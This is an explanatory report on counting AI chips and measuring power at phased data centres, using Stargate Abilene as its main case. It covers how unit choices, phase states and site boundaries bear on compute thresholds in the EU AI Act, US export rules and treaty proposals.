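# Counting AI chips and measuring power at data centres built in phases, for laws based on computing power

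## What is being counted, and in which units

An AI data centre is a building, or a group of neighbouring buildings, full of chips made for training and running AI models. Some laws and treaty proposals apply only above a set amount of computing power, so a verifier has to find out how much a given site has. The verifier may be a regulator, an auditor, a treaty inspector or an outside researcher. Large sites are difficult to assess because they open one building at a time, and the companies behind them publish figures in different units and for different dates, often without saying which unit or date applies.

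At the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, for example, the AI infrastructure developer Crusoe builds the eight buildings, the cloud company Oracle owns the chips inside, and OpenAI uses them. Crusoe (2025) announced the full campus in March 2025 with a total power capacity of 1.2 gigawatts, or 1,200 megawatts (MW), and room for up to 50,000 Nvidia chips in each building, or 400,000 in all. A year later, Chan (2026), in *Crusoe's 2025 Impact Report*, put the company's Abilene footprint at 2.1 gigawatts. In September 2026, an Oracle executive quoted in Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures* gave a figure of 618 MW. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026), an entry in the research group's public catalogue, which is based on satellite images, permits and company statements, lists 824 MW and the equivalent of 1,019,000 chips.

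None of these figures need be wrong, because they count different things.

| Published figure | What it counts | State and date |
|---|---|---|
| 2,100 MW | Facility power of this campus plus a 900 MW one next door for Microsoft | Planned, May 2026 |
| 1,200 MW | Facility power, eight buildings | Planned, March 2025 |
| 824 MW | IT power, eight buildings | Operational by estimate, 1 November 2026 |
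| 618 MW | IT power, six buildings | Delivered to the customer, September 2026 |
| 400,000 | Physical chips, eight buildings | Design maximum, March 2025 |
| 1,019,000 | H100-equivalents, eight buildings | Operational by estimate, 1 November 2026 |

### From the substation to the chip

The campus gets electricity through two substations, of 200 MW and 1,000 MW, and from an on-site gas-fired plant, which Crusoe's *Impact Report 2024* puts at 350 MW. The total of 1,550 MW is more than the buildings are likely to draw, since Crusoe planned the turbines partly as backup. The capacity of the supply equipment is therefore only an upper limit on consumption.

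Facility power is all the power a building draws. Some of it runs chillers, pumps and lights, and some turns to heat in transformers and power supplies. The rest, called IT power, feeds the servers and network equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* defines peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) as facility power capacity divided by IT power capacity. For Abilene, Epoch AI had six estimates of facility power, from 139 to 190 MW per building, and settled on 147 MW. IT power is 103 MW per building, so peak PUE is about 1.43. Eight buildings at 147 MW each total 1,176 MW, which rounds to Crusoe's figure of 1.2 gigawatts.

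The accelerators use only part of the IT power, because servers also contain ordinary processors, memory and networking parts. Epoch AI's factors for this generation of Nvidia hardware imply that about 59 MW of the building's 147 MW is rated chip power.

PUE is the energy a facility uses over some period divided by the energy its IT equipment uses. It is usually lower than peak PUE, because cooling uses the most power on the hottest days. Crusoe designed its data centres for an average PUE of 1.2 to 1.3. A verifier who divided 1,200 MW by 1.25 would get 960 MW of IT power for the campus, which is about 17% too high.

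Companies also mix the two kinds of megawatt. In the same impact report, Crusoe gave 206 MW for the first two buildings, due online in 2025, and 1.2 gigawatts for all eight. Eight buildings at the same rate would total only 824 MW, so the 206 MW is almost certainly IT power and the 1.2 gigawatts facility power, though Crusoe labelled neither. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) converts the developer's 1.4 gigawatts of IT power at Shackelford County, another Texas site, to about 2 gigawatts of facility power. Across the 96 sites in its catalogue, Epoch AI lists 15.1 gigawatts of IT power and 19.6 gigawatts of facility power, so a legal limit in megawatts that didn't specify which kind would be ambiguous by about 30%.

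### Rates and totals

A megawatt (MW) measures the rate at which energy is used, and a megawatt-hour (MWh) measures an amount of energy. A 147 MW building running at full capacity for a 30-day month (720 hours) would use about 106,000 MWh. Epoch AI estimates that idle time and maintenance bring average consumption down to 60–80% of capacity. At 70%, the building would use about 74,000 MWh over the month, an average draw of 103 MW. The building's IT capacity, which is the most its servers can draw, is also 103 MW, but only by coincidence.

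Computing has the same pair. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of them per second. Some legal thresholds limit the total used to train a model and others limit the rate at which a cluster can work, so a verifier often has to get from one to the other:

total FLOP = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation here means the average share of its peak rate that a chip achieves. Epoch AI puts the peak rate of the whole Abilene campus at 2.02 × 10²¹ operations per second. At an assumed utilisation of 40%, chosen only for illustration, the campus would perform about 2.1 × 10²⁷ operations in thirty days, and half the campus would perform the same number in sixty.

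Oracle seems to use "utilisation" differently, to mean the share of its chips allocated to customers. On the September call, it reported GPU utilisation of 97.9% while discussing how much of its fleet customers had renewed or bought (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the kind of chip Nvidia makes). Using 0.979 in the formula above would give well over twice the right answer in this example.

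### H100-equivalents

Chips differ too much for a bare count to mean a great deal, so analysts convert them into a common unit, the Nvidia H100. Epoch AI does it like this:

H100-equivalents = peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

"8-bit" means that each number takes up eight binary digits. Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to compute with, and Epoch AI chose this length because, as far as it knows, most frontier training runs use it. Nvidia's data sheet gives a figure twice as high for the H100 because it assumes sparsity, a way of skipping zeros that doesn't apply to most uses. For Abilene, the division gives about 1.02 million H100s, so each of the 400,000 newer chips counts as roughly two and a half H100s.

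A cluster's advertised computing power depends heavily on the number format. Oracle (2025) advertised Zettascale10, the cluster design in use at Abilene, at up to 16 zettaFLOPS (16 × 10²¹ operations per second) and up to 800,000 chips, but did not name the format. That is 20 × 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip, four times the 8-bit rate of the chips at Abilene. Oracle was probably counting operations on 4-bit numbers with sparsity, each of which doubles the rate. The cluster would be worth 8 million H100-equivalents at face value, but about 2 million on Epoch AI's convention with Abilene's chips.

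The formula has no term for memory. Two chips with the same 8-bit rate get the same score even if one has twice as much memory or reads it twice as fast, and these differences can determine how well a chip runs a large model for users. The formula also leaves out a chip's speed in other number formats, although Epoch AI thinks a finished model is more likely to use 4-bit integers than 8-bit numbers when answering requests.

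Networking is also missing, which may be the worst gap for some rules. Epoch AI adds up neighbouring buildings whether or not a network joins them. In March 2025 Crusoe described a separate network for each building at Abilene, but by that September Crusoe (2025) described a single network for the whole campus. Under a rule about connected chips, the count would be 127,000 H100-equivalents per building on the first description and 1,019,000 for the campus on the second.

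Rankings also change with the unit. Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana has the most IT power in Epoch AI's catalogue, at 1,037 MW, but ranks third by computing rate, at 818,000 H100-equivalents, behind Abilene and one other site.

Even counts of physical chips can be ambiguous. Nvidia's GB200 is a module with two B200 chips, and a GB200 NVL72 is a server with 72 B200 chips. Crusoe announced up to 50,000 "GB200 NVL72s" per building. Read literally, that is 3.6 million chips sharing 103 MW, or 29 watts each, which is far too low. Epoch AI takes such phrases to mean 50,000 B200 chips. However, an earlier announcement on Business Wire gave a figure of up to 100,000 GPUs per building, which would match 50,000 GB200 modules.

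### The states of a phase

A phase is a part of a site, usually one or more buildings, with its own schedule for construction, power and chips. It passes through six states:

- Announced: a company has published a plan.
- Permitted: the authorities have granted the approvals that the work needs.
- Under construction: crews are clearing land, putting up the building or fitting it out.
- Energised: the phase has a power supply and permission to draw from it, with or without chips inside.
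- Chips installed: the chips are in their racks, running or not.
- Operational: the chips have power and a network and are available for work.

Plans in the first two states can be sold or dropped. OpenAI planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts but dropped the plan, and Microsoft took the neighbouring 900 MW. CNA's *Google acquires Wyoming data center site from AI infrastructure firm Crusoe* reported in November 2026 that Crusoe had sold the site after handling the government approvals, and Google has yet to build there. Claims about construction can also be wrong. Cleanview, a company that sells data on such projects, compared satellite images of Project Matador with the website of its developer, Fermi America. The website listed the first stage of construction as complete, but the images showed no data centre building above ground.

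The later states can be months apart. Crews began clearing land for Abilene's first two buildings around the end of May 2024. Crusoe says that both had power within a year, that the first racks arrived in June 2025, and that the first phase was "up and running" by 30 September. Epoch AI counted only Building 1 as fully operational then, because trucks and construction equipment were still around Building 2, which it counted as fully operational from 24 December. So Building 2 had power for about half a year before it was fully in use.

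"Delivered" can describe either an empty data hall or a working cluster. Crusoe handed the first parts of a data hall to its tenant in April 2025, before any racks arrived. But when Oracle says it has delivered a building to its customer, Epoch AI assumes that the chips are in place and ready to use.

On 17 April 2026, Epoch AI wrongly listed four buildings at Abilene as operational, with a current capacity of 0.6 gigawatts of facility power. Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete from above. Five days later Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational, and Epoch AI's *Changelog* records the correction to two buildings and half the earlier capacity. Epoch AI now dates the second pair to 23 May. That may still be slightly early, because in June Oracle's *From the Q4 earnings call* reported that 42% of total capacity had been delivered, or about 3.4 buildings' worth. The 1 November entry is less certain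 still, because Epoch AI projected the last two buildings from the pace of Building 3 and Oracle has given no date for them. The latest figure that the chip owner's statements support is 618 MW.

Dated claims can be checked against each other. According to Converge Digest's *Oracle delivers big AI numbers but with escalating capex and guidance pressure*, Abilene had received more than 96,000 chips by Oracle's call on its second fiscal quarter, which ended in November 2025. In June 2026, 42% of 400,000 chips would be 168,000. Oracle then reported 131,000 more for the following quarter, which makes 299,000, and in September it claimed 75% of capacity, which is 300,000. The two totals nearly match, and they fit 50,000 chips a building better than 100,000. All the delivery figures come from Oracle, so this checks their consistency but is not independent evidence.

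The statement that Abilene has 400,000 chips was true of the design in March 2025, but false as a count of installed chips for at least the next eighteen months. An inspector who found 168,000 chips there in June 2026 couldn't have accused the operator of lying, because nobody had specified whether the figure referred to the design or to installed chips. A declaration that a verifier can check specifies the quantity, the unit, the buildings, the state of the chips and the date, for example "300,000 B200 chips installed in Buildings 1 to 6 as of 10 September 2026".

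### Two tasks and three levels of access

All of this assumes that the verifier knows where the site is. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes checking the declared uses of large-scale AI computing from making sure that there are no undeclared uses, which include unreported work at known data centres as well as hidden data centres and scattered collections of chips. For counting hardware, the distinction is instead between known and unknown sites. The two tasks are checking that a declared site is as its operator describes it and finding sites that nobody declared.

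The methods that follow serve mainly the first task. Finding undeclared sites needs different evidence, such as a count of all chips ever sold. That search is far from complete, even where nobody is hiding anything. Epoch AI estimates that its catalogue covers 45% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 78%. Much of the rest may be small sites, or older ones that Epoch AI deliberately leaves out.

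What a verifier can establish at a declared site depends on which of three levels of access it has. The first is outside observation, using satellite and drone images. These help date the installation of roofs and chillers, and the cooling equipment they show gives a rough idea of IT power. Epoch AI reckons that 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which for a 103 MW building gives a range of 74 to 144 MW. The images do not show how many racks are inside.

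Documents and meter records can show when a phase got its power and how many chips its owner paid for, provided that they have not been falsified and cover the right building. Anyone can read a published permit or the transcript of an earnings call, but getting purchase invoices, rack inventories and electricity readings usually requires the operator's consent or a legal power to demand them.

At the third level, an inspector can enter the building, count racks and compare serial numbers with the declaration. A single visit establishes the count only for that day.

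## What each rule asks to be counted

Most AI laws with a computing threshold count the operations used to train a model. An American order, since revoked, counted the speed of a cluster. European energy law counts the power of installed IT equipment, and a new American export rule counts the speed of the chips that Chinese and some other foreign firms can use from abroad. A site can be over one of these limits and under another, so a verifier has to know which rule applies before counting.

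The export rule is *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports. The rule's unit is total processing performance (TPP), a chip's peak speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on.

| Rule and status | Limit | State of the capacity | Site and period | Who reports |
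|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act; duties since August 2025 | 10²⁵ floating-point operations | Used, or certain to be used | No site; all training of one model | The model's provider |
| California SB 53; in force since January 2026 | 10²⁶ operations | Used, or intended for use | No site; original training and later changes | The developer |
| New York RAISE Act; in force from 1 January 2027 | 10²⁶ operations | Used | No site; training of one model | The developer |
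| US Executive Order 14110; revoked January 2025 | 10²⁰ operations per second | Theoretical peak, including clusters in development | One data centre; no period | Whoever acquires, develops or possesses the cluster |
| BIS rule; in force since 19 November 2026 | 12,000,000 TPP | Access that certain firms have or will have | One data centre or several linked ones; no period in the limit | Exporters and data centre operators, who need a licence |
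| EU Energy Efficiency Directive; in force | 500 kW | Installed IT power | A structure or group of structures; yearly | Owners and operators |
| Texas Senate Bill 6; in force | 75 MW | Requested facility power | A single site; on application | The customer seeking a grid connection |

### Operations used in training

The EU AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", and presumes that a model has them once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing this limit, or of learning that it will. According to the Act's recitals, the total includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, so a count of the main training run alone can be too low.

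The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 let a provider estimate the total from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and average utilisation. They also allow an estimate from the model itself. For the usual kind of language model, this is six times the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would come to 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. Providers may use any method that they judge accurate to within 30%. Outsiders seldom know the number of parameters or tokens for a commercial model, so they usually have to use the hardware formula.

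At 40% utilisation, one full building at Abilene would perform 10²⁵ operations in a little over a day and 10²⁶ in eleven and a half days. But a developer could also use it all year to answer users' requests and train nothing. A chip count gives an upper limit on the training a developer could have done at a site in a given time, and the verifier needs other evidence that any training took place.

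These laws count operations regardless of where the chips are. If a developer trains one model at three data centres, the operations at all three count, and a verifier with access to only one centre will miss those at the other two.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set their threshold at 10²⁶ operations. In California, the total covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material change. It also includes computing that the developer intends to use, so the law can apply to a developer before any site has done 10²⁶ operations. SB 53 doesn't make developers publish the total. In the EU, providers have to record their total in technical documentation, which the Commission's AI Office can request.

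None of the three laws weights an operation by the bit length of its numbers. A 4-bit multiplication counts as much as a 16-bit one, though it takes far less hardware. A developer who moves from 16-bit to 8-bit training can therefore reach the limit in about half the time on the same chips. California's definition includes both integer and floating-point operations, while the EU's covers only floating-point ones.

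The developer has to report, but its cloud company may hold the best evidence. Heim, Fist and colleagues argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that cloud companies could use billing information and basic technical data on their hardware to work out how much computing a customer has used. They wanted the same duties to apply to AI companies with their own data centres, so that a developer could not avoid them by classing its computing as internal.

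### The speed of a cluster

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for most models and a separate one for hardware. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power if its machines were in a single data centre, were connected by network links of more than 100 gigabits per second, and had a combined theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

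This test used theoretical speed, so utilisation didn't affect it. The order covered developing a cluster as well as possessing one, so a cluster could count before it was finished. The order didn't define what counted as a single data centre or specify the number format.

The second omission could change the chip count by a factor of two. Performing 10²⁰ operations per second takes about 50,500 H100s at 8-bit precision and about 101,000 at 16-bit, where each chip is half as fast. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) gives the same ratio for Nvidia's older A100, with a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 624 trillion at 8 bits. An operator who wanted to stay under the limit would naturally have quoted the lower, 16-bit figure.

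Suppose the order still applied and Oracle was filling a building at Abilene with chips. At 8 bits, the building would cross the limit with about 19,800 chips, when it was 40% full. At 16 bits, it would cross the limit with about 39,600, when it was 79% full. A finished building would be over the limit either way, so the number format would matter only while the racks were being installed. That could still mean months of disagreement over when the duty to report began.

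It also isn't obvious who would have had to report. Oracle, as the owner of the chips, would fit the order's wording most easily. It is less clear whether Crusoe's work on the buildings counts as developing the cluster.

In September 2024, BIS proposed a permanent reporting rule under the order. It excluded sparsity, raised the required network speed to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that the machines share a data centre. Companies would have reported each quarter on clusters they had or planned to acquire within six months. The proposal gave "integer or floating-point operations" as examples of what to count but still did not specify their bit length, and BIS never finalized it.

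### Computing for Chinese and other restricted firms

Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American AI chips in the mid-2020s, but it appeared they could rent time on them in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the new rule as a way to stop such rentals.

An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that restricted firms have, or will have, access to more than 12 million TPP there. A firm is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The limit applies "worldwide", but National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that chips installed in the United States have not been exported,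 so the rule does not cover renting them to a Chinese firm.

For a single chip:

TPP = 2 × peak multiply-accumulate rate (in trillions per second) × bit length

The formula has a 2 in it because a multiply-accumulate is two operations, a multiplication followed by an addition. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, and multiplying 1,979 by 8 gives about 15,832. At 16 bits the chip is half as fast but the bit length doubles, so the result is the same. Multiplying by bit length therefore mostly removes the ambiguity in the 2023 order.

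Multiplying a chip's speed by bit length, as TPP does, doesn't entirely remove the effect of number format, because some chips gain more speed than others from short numbers. The export regulations use whichever format gives the highest TPP. Nvidia's B300 has about the same 8-bit speed as the B200 but is much faster at 4 bits. National Law Review gives the B300 54,000 TPP and the B200 36,000. A B300 is therefore worth about 2.3 H100s by 8-bit speed and 3.4 by TPP, so a verifier using a published count of H100-equivalents based on 8-bit speed could underestimate a site's TPP by a third.

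BIS doesn't say how many chips the limit allows. National Law Review estimates that it takes 758 H100s, 334 B200s or 223 B300s to exceed it. Press figures differ because the number depends on the chip. Voice of America reported a limit of about 330 advanced Nvidia chips, while The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeated TechCrunch's figure of about 750 H100s or H200s. Epoch AI uses a slightly higher speed for the chips at Abilene than National Law Review does for the B200, which would lower the number from 334 to 298. At 72 chips per rack, the fifth rack crosses the limit on either figure.

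Only computing available to restricted firms counts towards the limit, and this can be a small part of the site's total. An operator with 10,000 H100s that rents 700 of them to a Chinese company provides about 11.1 million TPP and is under the limit. If it rents the same company another 100 at a second site, the total rises to about 12.7 million TPP, which is over the limit only if the two sites are "linked data centers".

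Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes linked data centres as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The link can be digital as well as physical. This is much broader than the 2023 order's test, which required a minimum network speed and applied only within a single data centre. An inspector who finds no special cable between two buildings hasn't shown that they are separate, because the software that assigns work to chips may treat the chips in both buildings as one pool.

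The limit is a speed, with no minimum length of time. On its wording, a customer with 800 H100s for one night would put the operator over it just as a customer with a year's lease would, unless BIS reads in some minimum. The wording also refers to access, which suggests that a customer's right to use chips could count even when the chips are idle. Customers often reserve more capacity than they use, so a log of completed jobs could give a lower figure than the contracts do. I would expect operators and BIS to disagree about this. <br>

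A second test is based on a restricted firm's share of a site's compute. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS now reads a 2023 export control as covering any data centre where a restricted firm is the exclusive or primary remote user, which it defines as using more than 50% of total compute. If a Chinese company rents 400 of the 600 H100s at a small site, that is only 6.3 million TPP, about half the new limit, but it is two thirds of the site's compute and so above the 50% threshold.

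"Total compute" could mean either installed capacity or capacity in use. If the site had 1,000 chips and customers rented only 600 of them, the same 400 chips would be 40% of installed capacity and 67% of the capacity in use.

BIS says the older control always worked this way and advises companies in violation to come forward, so for a site that opened in 2024, the verifier may need to find out who was using it then. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments contestable. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

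A customer can be restricted because of where its ultimate parent is headquartered. The exporter is also expected to obtain the data centre's checks on whether restricted persons directly or indirectly own or control its customers. Holland & Knight reads this as covering control as well as ownership. If a Chinese company bought one of the data centre's customers, the total could pass 12 million TPP even if no chips were moved.

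Access through intermediaries also counts. If a customer from an unrestricted country trains models for a Chinese company, BIS treats that as access for the Chinese company. The rule also exempts computing used exclusively for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, if someone files a report with BIS. To get the right total, a verifier would have to know who the data centre's customers serve and some of what they run.

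If a data centre can't or won't supply enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows about the restricted use, unless the exporter can resolve the doubt. Someone on the operator's side must also get a licence if the operator starts using chips it already has to provide restricted access above the limit. Operators that were doing so before publication have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date.

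The rule creates one regular set of chip records. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that, to use this exception, exporters must report each month on the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP and the quantity. Adding up these reports would show how many chips had gone to an American company in Malaysia, for example, but not when the company installed them or in which building.

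### Installed and requested power

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive applies to data centres with at least 500 kW of installed IT power, whether or not they do any AI work. Under a regulation the Commission adopted in March 2024, their owners or operators report each year to a European database. The reports include installed IT power, total energy consumption and the energy used by IT equipment over the previous calendar year. The Commission publishes aggregated figures and keeps those for individual sites confidential.

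A verifier with access to these reports could use installed IT power to set a rough upper limit on the number of chips, and annual energy use to help show whether the equipment was running. But the reports don't contain a chip count, and a phase that opened in November may not be noticeable in the annual total. The definition of a data centre as a structure or group of structures also leaves it unclear whether a campus like Abilene needs one report or eight.

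In Texas, Senate Bill 6 of 2025 covers customers who request a new or larger grid connection for at least 75 MW of demand at a single site. They must disclose whether they are pursuing a similar request elsewhere in the state and give details of their backup generators. The power counted is what the facility requests, which may be years before the chips arrive. Disclosing similar requests matters because a developer can apply in several places and build in only one, so adding up applications would count the same planned data centre more than once.

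BIS used megawatts in its guidance of May 2025, which advised exporters to look more closely at data centres above 10 MW. A site of that size could hold about 10,000 H100s, or 158 million TPP, which is thirteen times the new limit. Malaysia may ask for both chip and power figures. According to The Vanguard USA, its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use.

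### Limits in treaty proposals

Some proposed treaties would regulate much smaller clusters than any of these laws do. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* and found that four set numerical limits. The strictest is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). The others are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre.

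| Proposal | Training banned above | Training licensed or monitored above | Cluster speed banned above | Cluster licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | None | 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | None | None | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |

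Scher and colleagues also propose banning further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP. Outside monitored facilities, they would limit chips kept together to 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth at 2025 prices. This limit applies regardless of utilisation, but the number of chips it allows depends on how they are converted to H100-equivalents. It would allow seven B300s by 8-bit speed, but only four by TPP.

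Dividing a rule's training limit by its cluster limit gives the time a cluster at the limit, running at full theoretical speed, would need to reach the training limit. In *A Narrow Path*, a cluster at the maximum permitted speed would take 10⁸ seconds, or a little over three years, to reach the ban on training. In *Keep the Future Human*, it would take 116 days. Under Executive Order 14110, a cluster at the reporting limit could have produced a reportable model in less than twelve days, or about a month at 40% utilisation. A slightly smaller cluster would have taken only slightly longer, so a developer could easily have trained a reportable model without having a reportable cluster.

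The same calculation shows a gap in the strictest proposal. At 40% utilisation and 8-bit precision, 16 H100s would take two and a half years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so the chip limit protects well against a banned training run. But the same chips would pass 10²² operations in about nine days, so a developer could train at that scale in an unmonitored building, even though the agreement requires approval and monitoring.

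How a limit on computing speed applies depends largely on which chips are counted together. Koopmanschap and Barten take the strict view that monitoring must cover every combination of chips that could exceed the limit. They also warn that training methods that need less communication between chips make it easier to spread a training run over several sites. A treaty that counted each building separately would then miss a cluster spread across several small buildings.

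### The limits in chips and megawatts

Converting a limit on total operations into a number of chips requires assuming a period and a utilisation rate. The first five rows below assume 90 days at 40% utilisation, and halving the period would double the number of chips. The rows for FLOP/s use 8-bit speed, and the number of chips would also double at 16 bits. The power figures use Epoch AI's estimates for a building at Abilene, which work out at about 2.1 kW of IT power per B200, or 2.9 kW including cooling and losses.

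| Limit | H100s | B200s | IT power of the B200s (MW) | Facility power (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 2 | 1 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 160 | 64 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 1,600 | 640 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 16,000 | 6,400 | 13 | 19 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 160,000 | 64,000 | 130 | 190 |
| 16 H100-equivalents | 16 | 6 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 51 | 20 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 510 | 200 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
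| 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 5,100 | 2,000 | 4.1 | 5.8 |
| 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 50,500 | 19,800 | 41 | 58 |
| 12,000,000 TPP | 758 | 334 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| 500 kW of IT power | 500 | 240 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 75 MW of facility power | 53,000 | 25,500 | 53 | 75 |

For the last two rows, the H100 column uses Koopmanschap and Barten's rule of thumb of 1 kW per chip, which is on the low side. Nvidia rates a server with eight H100s at up to 10.2 kW, or nearly 1.3 kW per chip, which would reduce the 500 to about 390. The cluster limit in the 2023 order is equivalent to 50,500 H100s, which would need 51 MW at 1 kW each or 64 MW at Nvidia's rating, while B200s with the same total speed would need about 41 MW. With each new generation of chips, a site can therefore do more computing within a limit in megawatts, and a smaller site can reach a limit in operations per second.

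The 334 B200s that exceed the BIS limit draw less than 1 MW even with cooling, which is too little for satellites to pick out reliably. At Abilene they would take up less than 1% of one building. Their IT power is above 500 kW, so they would still bring a European data centre under the energy reporting duty. The operator's annual report would show the power but not the customers, and the BIS limit depends on both.

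## Setting the site boundary and dating each phase

Many of these rules apply to a "data centre" or a "site", but few define where one ends. A verifier has to decide which buildings count as one site, and then when each came into use.

### Which buildings belong together

Epoch AI treats buildings as one data centre if they are near each other, share a hardware owner or facility operator, and contain chips specialised for AI. The buildings do not have to be networked. Epoch AI's rule of thumb for "near" is less than 10 km.

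For Stargate Abilene, Epoch AI counts eight buildings, but the campus has two neighbours. Right beside it, Crusoe is developing two buildings for Microsoft, which Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* (2026) lists as a separate site. About 20 km away is the Shackelford County campus. The developer there is a different company, Vantage, but Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* (2026) gives the same chip owner and user as at Abilene. The planned total depends on which of these a rule takes in:

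| Boundary rule | What it takes in | Planned IT power (MW) | Planned H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each building separately | One Abilene building | 103 | 127,000 |
| Same chip owner, under 10 km | Oracle's eight buildings | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Same developer, under 10 km | Oracle's eight and Microsoft's two | 1,496 | 2,500,000 |
| Same chip owner, under 25 km | Oracle's eight and Shackelford County | 2,224 | 4,642,000 |
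| Any owner, under 25 km | All three campuses | 2,896 | 6,123,000 |

Epoch AI's rule could arguably produce the third row, because it accepts a shared facility operator and Crusoe is behind both campuses. Crusoe (2026) combines them into a "full Abilene site" of 2.1 gigawatts. For a declaration about chips, the chip owner is probably the better starting point, since it should have the inventory. But a rule based only on ownership would let two companies split a large site between them, so the rule also needs a distance or network test.

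A shared power supply is a poor basis for setting the site boundary. Abilene's first two buildings opened on a 200 MW substation, and if the 1,000 MW substation feeds the other six, grouping buildings by substation would split the campus into two sites. Power equipment can also be on someone else's land. When Epoch AI measured the land area of data centres, it included adjacent substations whether or not they were on the same property, but left out a power plant further away.

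One way to avoid committing to a single boundary rule is to list every building once, with its location, chip owner, operator, substation and network, and then add up the entries a given law covers. Data Center Map's *About our Data* describes a commercial directory with a similar structure, in which a campus or shared building is a "parent" and each facility within it, which may be only a few rooms, is a "child". Adding a parent's total to those of its children would double-count the facilities.

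### Training runs that use several sites

Microsoft's Fairwater data centres in Wisconsin and Georgia are roughly 1,000 km apart, too far for any sensible distance rule to treat them as one site. But Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* lists both under a project called "Microsoft AI WAN" (wide-area network), and OpenAI probably uses both. If a network lets them work on the same model, whether they count as one cluster or two sites depends on the purpose.

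Suppose a treaty banned training above 10²⁷ operations, and a developer trained one model on all the chips at both sites at 40% utilisation. Together, the sites would reach the limit in about twelve days. The Wisconsin chips would have performed 3.7 × 10²⁶ operations and the Georgia chips 6.3 × 10²⁶, so an inspector who checked only one site would find no violation. Since a training-compute threshold applies to operations wherever they happen, the site boundary only determines where inspectors go.

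Meta may be doing something similar over shorter distances. *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster*, from the newsletter measuredai, reports that the Prometheus cluster also includes rented capacity elsewhere in the region. If that's right, a boundary drawn around the campus would miss part of the cluster. Satellite images can't show whether the sites work as one cluster, because a fibre link looks the same whether it carries training traffic or email. The verifier would need network plans or records of the computing jobs.

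### What each source can date

| Source | What it can date | What it can't date |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-2 satellite images | Land clearing, new buildings, roofs | Cooling equipment, or anything indoors |
| Images of 30 cm per pixel or finer | Chillers and their fans, generators, the end of outdoor work | Arrival or first use of chips |
| Permits and other filings | Planned buildings and generators, intended completion | Actual completion |
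| Company statements | First operation, deliveries | Individual buildings, in many cases |
| Infrared drone video | Heat coming from a building on the day of the flight | When the heat began |

Sentinel-2 images are free and frequent, but one pixel covers about 10 metres, so they show little beyond land clearing and roofs. Sharper images cost money, so researchers buy fewer of them. Epoch AI has five high-resolution images of Abilene, taken two to four months apart. A row of chillers that appears in one image but not the one before could have arrived at any time in between.

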